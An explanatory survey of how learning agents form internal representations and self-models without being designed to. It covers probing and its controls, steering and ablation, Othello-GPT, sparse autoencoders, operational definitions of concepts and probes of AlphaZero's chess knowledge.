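# How Learning Agents Form Concepts and Self-Models Without Being Designed To

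## Learning agents and what it means for a representation to emerge

A learning agent is a computer program that receives observations, chooses actions, and changes with training. It might play games, steer a robot, or write text. Designers usually specify what the agent should achieve and let training determine how. Researchers who look inside a trained agent often find information that nobody designed it to keep, such as its location in a building or whether its last step ended against a wall. This information, held in the numbers the agent computes as it runs, is called a representation. A representation can be about the outside world or about the agent itself, in which case it is called a self-model. It is often harder than it seems to tell how much of a representation came from training and how much the designers put in.

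### A robot in twenty-five rooms

A simple example of an agent is a small robot in a building of twenty-five square rooms, arranged five by five, with doors between some neighbouring rooms. One room contains a charging dock. Each run of the task, called an episode, starts with the robot in a random room. At every step, the robot senses which of the room's four walls have doors (its observation), then moves north, east, south or west (its action). A step that reaches the dock earns a reward of 1 point, and every other step earns 0.

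The robot cannot observe the full state. Four walls, each with or without a door, allow at most sixteen patterns, so some of the twenty-five rooms must look identical. The robot can tell these rooms apart only by the route it took. This is why a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, is generally defined over the agent's history as well as its current observation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), together with the task, to a probability for each possible next action.

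### Weights, activations and memory

In most of the agents relevant here, the policy is a neural network. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Training sets the weights, which are the multipliers in those sums, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. The units' outputs are the activations, which change with every input. If the building is always the same, training can store its layout in the robot's weights, but the robot's current position can only be represented in its activations.

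In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) used a network of this sort to steer an agent through a small simulated maze. The network receives 36 numbers giving the distance and colour of the walls along twelve sight lines. It passes these through layers of 64 units each and outputs probabilities for four actions: turn left, turn right, go forward and stay. Liu and Borisyuk formally define a layer as representing a feature if some mapping takes the layer's activations to that feature. This definition is lenient, since a layer can satisfy it even if the agent never uses the information.

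A network that sees only the current observation cannot separate two identical rooms. A recurrent network can, because it feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, use the plainest version:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the list of activations that serves as memory, W and U are weights, and f sets negative numbers to zero. The formula has no term for position. But if the input includes the robot's last move, training may find weights that make a move east shift h one way and a move west shift it back, so that h holds a running count of columns.

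The LSTM and the GRU, two common variants of the recurrent network, add learned gates that control what the memory keeps and what it overwrites. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) shows how much memory can matter. An LSTM agent trained without vision to walk to given coordinates in simulated houses succeeded 95% of the time in houses it had never visited, but almost never when its memory was limited to the latest observation.

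### How training changes the agent

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. It starts from random weights, so at first the robot wanders and learns nothing useful until it reaches the dock by chance. The algorithm then computes a return for each step, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount slightly below 1 for every step of delay. At a discount of 0.99, docking on the tenth move contributes about 0.91 to the return at the first step, and docking on the fiftieth contributes about 0.61. In the common actor-critic setup, a second output of the network, called the critic, predicts the return. The algorithm makes actions more probable if they did better than predicted and less probable if they did worse. It never specifies what any activation inside the network should be.

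Self-supervised learning replaces reward with prediction. The robot could learn to predict which walls of the next room have doors. One step later it observes the right answer, so no human has to label it. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network gives to the observation that came next. Language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting the next word or word fragment.

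Agents also differ in whether they have an explicit model of their surroundings. A model-based agent has one, either given or learned, and uses it to predict the results of actions before taking them. The robot, for example, would compute where "east, then north" leads and compare that with the alternatives. A model-free agent learns its policy, or its estimates of future reward, directly from experience. "Model-free" describes the training method, however, and the finished network could still contain a model. Zhu notes that choosing actions well may require a policy to capture parts of the environment's dynamics implicitly. If a model-free agent does contain a predictive model, it formed during training without a designer building it in.

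Concept learning counts as "unsupervised" here if nobody labelled the concept for the agent, even if the agent received reward for something else. The robot at its dock qualifies. Some researchers use the word more strictly. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers and robot arms with no demonstrations and no rewards. The agents learned by distinguishing states that occurred later in the same run from states taken from other runs.

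### Four degrees of design

Suppose the trained robot reliably finds the dock, and a probe (a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations) recovers the number of the room the robot is in. How surprising this is depends on how the room number got into the activations.

A programmer may have built in the record of the agent's column by hand, with a routine that adds one to a counter at every move east, subtracts one at every move west, and passes the result to the network. Classical robotics takes a similar approach. Its standard technique, simultaneous localisation and mapping, makes position-finding and map-building explicit parts of the program. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) opposed this approach in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, proposing that navigation could instead emerge as "the by-product" of learning to maximise reward.

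Alternatively, the designers build a module and let training fill it. They might reserve twenty-five units, one per room, force exactly one to be active at a time, and let training determine how doors and moves change which unit is active. *Neural Map* (2017) describes a real agent with this type of memory. The memory is a grid laid over the environment, with a list of numbers in each cell, and the agent can write only to the cell for its current location. The designers supply the grid and the agent's coordinates on it, and training determines what the agent writes.

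An added training objective is harder to see, because the network itself may look generic. The robot gets one more output, and training penalises the distance between that output and its true position. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a model-free recurrent agent this way to forage for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid. They could decode the agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from its activations. Their abstract attributes the agent's planning-like behaviour to "purely" emergent dynamics. But when they removed the position objective, decoding fell to chance and performance in large arenas dropped. The position code, at least, was there because they had trained the agent to report its position.

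Added objectives can be less direct. Mirowski and colleagues trained some of their maze agents to predict the depth of the scene, and some to predict whether they had passed the current spot before. In one fixed maze, position could be decoded with 95.4% accuracy from an agent that predicted depth, and with 88.6% accuracy from a plain recurrent agent trained on reward alone. The first agent also had a second recurrent layer and received its own velocity as an input, so the difference can't be attributed to depth prediction alone. In another maze, accuracy was 62.3% for the depth-predicting agent and 87.8% for the plain one. Most of the position information was therefore present without the extra objective, which did not reliably add to it.

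In the remaining case, the representation is a by-product. The robot earns reward only at the dock, and nothing in its design or training refers to position, but position can still be read out. This is what it means for a representation to "emerge". The agent of Hawes and Nolan is a good real example. It moves along a track 200 units long and earns 20 points for stopping between units 95 and 105, with a penalty of 0.2 for each needless stop. It senses its speed, whether it is in the dark zone at either end, and whether a reward has just arrived. On half the trials a signal also marks the reward zone; on the other half the agent has to estimate how far it has travelled. After training, two numbers summarising the activity of its 512 recurrent units were enough to decode its location.

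The two researchers then held those two numbers fixed. At values that normally go with places far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track, while at values for the zone itself, it stopped all along the track. The agent also stopped in the right place when its speed was halved or doubled, so it was not merely counting time steps. Only about half of the training runs succeeded well enough for the analysis, so the finding concerns agents that had mastered the task. The task also favoured the result, because reward depended on place and the speed signal was exactly what an agent needs to add up to track its position. Calling the representation a "by-product" means that nobody aimed training at it, though the designers' choices still affected how likely it was to emerge.

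The following sections classify each result by how much of it was designed: hand-coded, a module with learned contents, an added objective, or a by-product. The classification applies to each representation, not to the agent as a whole. For example, the blind navigation agent of Wijmans and colleagues receives its position and heading as input, so its representation of position is at the hand-coded end. The map of open floor that can be decoded from its memory is a by-product, because no module, label or objective was added to produce it.

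### Reward does not always produce the representation

A robot can sometimes navigate without knowing its location. In a building without loops, a robot that keeps following one wall will eventually reach the dock. Mirowski and colleagues found that agents with no memory performed fairly well in mazes with a fixed goal, and suspected that these agents were following walls or simply reacting to what was in view.

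*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measured how often agents learn the hidden state of their task from reward. The tasks are small automata, machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the simplest, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent is rewarded only if the machine ends in an accepting state. With a weak learning algorithm, agents did no better than random play on this task, and a probe could not recover the state. The same kind of network tracked the state perfectly when trained directly on the right answers, so it had enough capacity for the task.

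With a stronger algorithm and 153 new automata, whether the agents represented the state adequately depended heavily on the automaton's structure. In 103 of the automata, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same successor, so the effect of early symbols never disappears. The agents failed on 86 of these and on 20 of the other 50.

In most of these failures, the agent also earned poor reward. Agents reached at least 85% of the best achievable reward on 28 of the 153 automata, and the state was readable on 26 of those. Adding an objective that trained the agent to output the true state made little difference on easy tasks but helped a great deal on hard ones. When the task was to track a binary number's remainder after division by three, training on reward alone recovered 99% as much of the state as training with the added objective. It recovered 31% as much when the divisor was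 eleven.

Allchin also tested self-supervised prediction, which can make it hard to tell an added objective from a by-product. The agent had to predict an extra input that revealed the true state with some fixed probability and was noise otherwise. Even at a probability of one in ten, this made the state much easier to read, though most of the gain came from seeing the extra input and the rest from having to predict it. At a probability of one, the agent would be predicting the state itself, so its representation of the state would not be a by-product. For any agent trained on prediction, it therefore matters whether the predicted data already contained the quantity in question.

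### Emergence as a sudden jump

"Emergence" has another common use in AI. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) identifies two meanings in the literature on language models: capacities that nobody explicitly trained into a model, and abrupt jumps in accuracy as models grow. The second goes back to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

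Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates an objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023, that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. In the addition example, suppose for simplicity that every answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers then correspond to roughly 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. Single-digit accuracy therefore rises more gradually, by 21 points over the first doubling in size and 50 points over nearly four more doublings. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two distinct groups.

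In reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues found that performance often rose sharply once a network passed a critical depth, which was 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. A simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target with a 4-layer network, but walked there upright with 16 layers.

A jump of this kind is a change in performance across networks of different sizes. It does not show what any of the networks represents, and a by-product can form without such a jump. Krakauer and colleagues make the related point that, across the sciences, emergence requires a new and more compact description of a system but not an abrupt change. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze agents, whose networks stayed the same size throughout, activity tuned to location developed early in training and stabilised while the agents were still learning to use the shortcut.

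## What counts as a concept inside a network, and how to test for it

Liu and Borisyuk's lenient definition, on which a layer represents whatever can be read from it, counts too many things as concepts. In the version of the robot with one unit per room, only the current room's unit is active. A probe can therefore read off whether the robot is in the top row, whether the room's number is prime, or which group the room falls in for any of the 33,554,432 ways to sort twenty-five rooms into a "yes" group and a "no" group. It is implausible that the robot has a concept for every one of these sortings.

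A stricter definition adds requirements. A representation of a property is a concept to the extent that it meets four conditions, which get harder to meet as the list goes on:

1. Decoding: a probe can read the property from the agent's activations.
2. Controls: the probe does better on those activations than on an untrained network or the raw input, and better with the true labels than with shuffled ones.
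3. Intervention: changing the representation changes the agent's behaviour in the way the property predicts.
4. Transfer: the representation does the same work in situations that training did not cover.

These conditions help to separate a concept from a correlate. Rooms in the top row never have a north door, so a unit that responds to a missing north door will be active in every room there. To tell whether a unit responds to the missing door or to the top row, a researcher needs to test it in a room with only one of those properties, such as a room in a lower row with no north door.

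"Prime-numbered rooms" has a different problem. The category exists only in the observer's description, and nothing in the agent treats those rooms alike. A probe can still learn to pick them out, because the activations identify each room and the training labels supply the grouping.

### Probes and their controls

To build a probe, a researcher runs the trained agent, records the activations x at one layer, and labels each record with the true value of the property. The researcher trains the probe on most of the records, leaving the agent's weights alone, and scores it on the rest. A linear probe computes

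p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can miss information that no weighted sum will extract. A non-linear probe has the opposite weakness, because it may do the work itself. As Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out, if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

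High accuracy can therefore mean very little. Suppose the robot spends equal time in all twenty-five rooms, and a probe uses its activations to predict whether it is in the top row, with 92% accuracy. Only five rooms are in the top row, so always answering "no" would score 80%. If the researcher shuffles the labels at random across the records, the probe has nothing to learn and its accuracy falls to about 80%. Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, is 12 points, which looks respectable.

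The same probe can also be trained on the raw input, which is the four wall readings. All five top-row rooms lack a north door. If two of the other twenty rooms also lack one, the rule "no north door means top row" is right in 23 of 25 rooms, or 92%. A probe on an untrained network could reach the same score if the network passes on the wall readings, even in scrambled form. The probe therefore passes the shuffled-label control but fails the other two, so it gives no evidence that training taught the robot anything about rows.

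Hewitt and Liang designed a tougher version of the label control. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising individual words. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The non-linear probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. Shrinking the non-linear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6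 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity has also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels of this kind, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Activations that identify a word also determine any label attached to that word, however arbitrary, so a high score on random labels can come from the representation as well as from the probe's capacity to memorise.

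The right control also depends on what other information the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position in the chain alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The score was the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

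### Changing the activations

A probe that passes every control still shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does. Ablation removes something. If v is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, then

x′ = x − (v·x)v

deletes whatever part of x lies along v. A cruder version sets a unit to zero or to its average value. Steering adds something instead:

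x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. (Concept injection, which tests whether language models can report on their own states, is a use of steering.)

Steering usually gives better evidence than ablation because it allows a more specific prediction. If ablating a direction makes the robot wander, the researcher has shown only that the ablation disrupted its behaviour. But if the dock is in the middle row, and pushing the activations towards "top row" makes the robot head south even from the bottom row, that is hard to explain unless the policy uses the direction to determine which row the robot is in.

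Both methods can go wrong. A strong push can produce activations that the network never reaches on its own, and its behaviour then may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network may compensate, or later layers may restore the information from copies the researcher did not change.

### The Othello experiment

The standard example of decoding followed by intervention is a network that learned the board game Othello. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network of the kind used for language, to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. They encoded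 each move as one of sixty arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can move, and did not give the network the rules or the board.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

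They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates that each type of probe reached at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the worry that the non-linear probe, not the network, computed the board. The results for the untrained network weaken this objection, since the same probe got nowhere near 1.7% there. They don't rule it out, because training might have produced activations from which the probe could compute the rest.

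The intervention is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose one square, say a white disc to be turned black, and used the probe to work out how to change the activations:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading p(x) is from the altered board B′, so repeated small steps move the activations until the probe reads B′. They did this at one layer and then at every later layer, because otherwise the later layers would restore the old board from activations that still contained it. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it.

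On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the training games could not have included those boards. The board representation is also a by-product.

### What later work changed

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion resulted from how the discs were labelled. The network codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75.0% with the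 old ones. Simple steering, which adds one vector per changed square at each layer, cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A linear probe can compute little by itself, so these results largely answer the objection that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board is only part of the explanation. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Steering the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network was using the board there too. Presumably it also has some shortcut for nearly full boards, where most of the empty squares are legal moves.

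The basic finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks.

It is less clear whether the board meets the transfer condition. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of two games. One mixture paired ordinary Othello with a variant that has a different starting position and removes trapped discs instead of changing their colour. Probe directions learned from ordinary Othello steered the network's internal board in the variant almost as well as the variant's own directions did. Another test kept the rules the same but scrambled the symbols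 that name the squares. The directions for the two sets of symbols had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. Random directions reach only 0.68 after the same treatment, so the network had learned one board structure for both sets of symbols. But in each test the network had trained on both games, so the results are evidence that it shares structure between familiar situations, not that it transfers structure to new ones.

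In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on Othello relies on the board when it learns new tasks. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that organises what it has learned around the board should treat such sequences alike. They made up many small tasks by assigning each board a random 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games. One score measured whether it gave the same answer for the same board, and the other whether it gave different answers for different boards, with 1 as perfect. The Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not helped on either score.

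The networks tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the board itself, the networks often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. That makes sense, since they had previously been trained only to predict legal moves.

None of this contradicts the intervention results, which concern how the network chooses moves in Othello, not how it learns other tasks. The Othello board representation meets three of the four conditions (decoding, controls and intervention), but its transfer is partial at best. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that the interventions establish that the network has a representation with a role in prediction, but that calling it a world model does not give the network the other abilities people associate with understanding.

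### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only properties that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations x as a combination of a few features from a large set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the standard form:

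a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The list a records how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. The W terms are learned weights and the b terms are learned offsets. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. Another version, Top-K, drops this penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and name the feature after what they judge those inputs to have in common.

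That last step is easy to get wrong, and the usual scores do not reveal the mistake. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The baselines nearly matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and did slightly better on editing behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that its own matching scores dropped sharply when random activations replaced a trained autoencoder, while one existing measure hardly changed.

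Othello is a useful check because researchers know what the features should be. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, although a linear probe can read almost the whole board from the same network.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is a straight direction, but many concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. An autoencoder could capture the loop with a small, fixed group of features that together reproduce every day, or it could give each stretch of the loop its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two approaches, a pattern they call dilution.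 The concept is then spread across many overlapping features, with no compact group that captures the whole.

Someone who inspects such features one at a time may find several that each represent part of the week without realising that they belong together. Steering with one feature can also fail, because it pushes the activations off the loop. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The autoencoder may still contain the information about the whole structure. In tests with artificial data, the researchers recovered the curved surfaces by grouping features according to which ones tended to be active together and which ones excluded each other. They mainly criticise the habit of treating one feature as one concept.

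### Three grades of concept learning

Zhang and colleagues propose a more exact account of what it means for features to match a concept. They treat a human concept as a set of examples, C. A group of one or more features also picks out a set, θ, namely all the inputs that activate every feature in the group. Learning the concept means bringing the two sets into line, and they distinguish three grades:

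- Detection: θ covers all of C, apart from examples of probability zero, but may include other things.
- Separation: θ covers all of C and nothing else in the data.
- Approximation: the total mismatch between C and θ is at most some small ε, counting possible inputs outside the data as well.

For the robot, a feature that is active in all five top-row rooms and in ten other rooms detects "top row". A feature that is active only in those five rooms separates "top row". To approximate "top row", the feature must also stay inactive for nearly all readings that are not from a top row, including readings the robot has never had.

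The framework also explains why one feature is often not enough to separate a concept from everything else. A ReLU feature divides the space of activations with one flat boundary, so it works only if all the concept's examples lie on one side and everything else lies on the other. Separating a concept surrounded by others takes several boundaries, and therefore several features. In an artificial example of this kind, the match between features and concept rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

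Features in a real language model matched concepts poorly. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B for features that mean "starts with this letter". For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the right words and word fragments. That feature approximately matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

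Detection alone is easy to achieve, since a feature that is always active detects every concept. Approximation partly meets the transfer condition because it takes unfamiliar inputs into account. But none of the grades refers to behaviour, so a feature could reach the highest grade even if the network never used it. The grades therefore make the decoding condition more precise but cannot replace intervention.

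### An earlier operational definition

Some years earlier, Ried, Eva and colleagues had defined concepts for a much simpler agent in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019). The agent sees one of 27 objects, identified only by a number, and predicts the result of one of six experiments, such as weighing the object or holding it near a compass. Each experiment has three possible results, and the agent rewards itself for a correct prediction. Each object has a mass, a charge and a size, which the agent cannot observe. Each of these variables has three possible values and determines the results of two experiments.

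The agent has three layers: 27 nodes for the objects, 9 in the middle, and 18 for the predictions. To decide, it takes a random walk from the object to one middle node and from there to a prediction. The probability of stepping from node i to node j is

P(j|i) = hᵢⱼ / Σₖ hᵢₖ

where h is the strength of a connection, and reward strengthens the connections that the walk used. On Ried and colleagues' definition, a set of middle nodes represents a variable if every object connects strongly to exactly one node in the set. In other words, the labels must be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, as "light", "medium" and "heavy" are. Over 20 trained agents, their analysis of the connections found 3.00 ± 0.32 hidden variables on average, and the true number was three.

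They also left one pairing of an object with an experiment out of training. Agents with a middle layer later predicted its result correctly 69% of the time (± 25), compared with one in three by chance. Agents without a middle layer stayed at chance, although they had learned the trained pairs in about 10,000 rounds, compared with 5 million for agents with one.

This definition needs no probe, which might memorise the labels, because the connections can be inspected directly. It also nearly guarantees the intervention condition, since every decision has to pass through a middle node. The held-out pair is a modest test of transfer, because the object and the experiment are both familiar and only their combination is new. Ried and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which says that a thinker with the concepts "red", "van" and "house" must be able to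 think of a red house as well as a red van. They claim only partial success by that standard.

One of their requirements, that each variable must affect at least two experiments, would be worth adding to any definition. Without it, a middle node could be a copy of one experiment's result.

The drawback is that the designers supplied much of the structure. The middle layer's contents are learned, but the designers built the layer itself and gave it nine nodes, exactly enough for three variables with three values each. In preliminary tests, extra nodes slowed learning only slightly, but too few seriously hindered abstraction. The definition also relies on only one node being active at a time. In an ordinary neural network, many units are active at once, which is why researchers need probes and sparse autoencoders.

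### Three hard cases

Consider a random network from which a probe can read position. A recurrent network with random weights already mixes each input into its memory, so if the robot's moves are among the inputs, traces of recent moves remain there and a probe can add them up. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in Othello, where a linear probe on the untrained network was wrong 26.7% of the time and a constant guess 47%. Position in such a network is not a learned concept, because a trained network has to beat this baseline before its training gets any credit. (Position probes in agents that play the game NetHack face the same problem.)

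If a designer keeps the random memory fixed and trains only the output weights to find the dock, the agent may use the position traces. An intervention on them would then succeed even though the untrained-network control fails. The four conditions are therefore not strictly nested, because an agent can use a representation of position that training did not form.

A network's activations can also contain a property that the network never uses. Probes cannot show whether a property is used because, as Vafa and colleagues note, many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations. For example, Cao and colleagues fed Othello-GPT games that contained illegal moves, and linear probes could distinguish the illegal moves from legal ones and identify which rule had been broken. They have not yet tested whether changing this information changes the network's predictions.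 Until someone does, "illegal move" is a decodable property and not a concept. Even if the change had no effect, that would only show that the property made no difference to the behaviour tested, since it might matter in situations that the researchers did not try.

Finally, a network could have a concept for which humans have no word, since none of the four conditions requires a name. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) that machines do have such concepts, and researchers have looked for new ones in the chess program AlphaZero. Training a probe requires labels, so the search has to start from something like a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, Zhang and colleagues found one feature for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs to do with sorting. The inputs that activated both were words such as "add", "insert" and "delete", a sensible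 group with no everyday name. A researcher could use these examples in place of a name, steer the network with both features together, and check whether words from the group become more probable, including words that weren't used to find it.

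## Concepts learned from playing games

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is the fullest example of concepts arising from self-play. It started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. Chess players have named the game's concepts over centuries, and programmers have turned many of them into formulas, so researchers can compare what AlphaZero learned with what people already knew.

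AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choices and the final result. The designers chose an input that marks where every piece stands, laid out each layer like a board, and coded the search by hand. But nothing in the training refers to king safety or a pinned pawn, so if the network represents these concepts, they are by-products of training.

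### Probing for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took other concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as threats, mobility and king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves.

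They then drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's twenty layers and at many points in training. A layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large probe weights, which forced each probe to rely on a small part of the layer. They scored numerical concepts by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of both answers and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

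The result is a grid for each concept, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. Two edges of the grid serve as controls, since layer zero is the raw input and step zero is the untrained network. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), also reports that probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. Many chess concepts scored low along both edges and high only in the trained network's deeper layers, so the probes were detecting something that training had added.

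### What AlphaZero learned, and when

Probes began to detect many concepts around step 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, probe scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Stockfish's overall evaluation, which combines many of the other concepts, was almost undetectable early in training, but from step 64,000 the probes predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Check and the chance to capture the enemy queen became detectable over the first few layers. The probe score for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that the network takes the opponent's possible replies into account. A second training run, from different random weights, gave similar results.

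The probes never detected some concepts well, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Most of the other failures also involved pawns. This may be a limitation of the probes, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and a probe restricted to a few activations can miss information spread over many squares.

Scores for other concepts, such as threats and material imbalance (an uneven trade of different kinds of pieces), peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information as an intermediate step and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer with 270 million weights. Accuracy in detecting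 concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", but lower accuracy could also mean that the same information is there in a different form.

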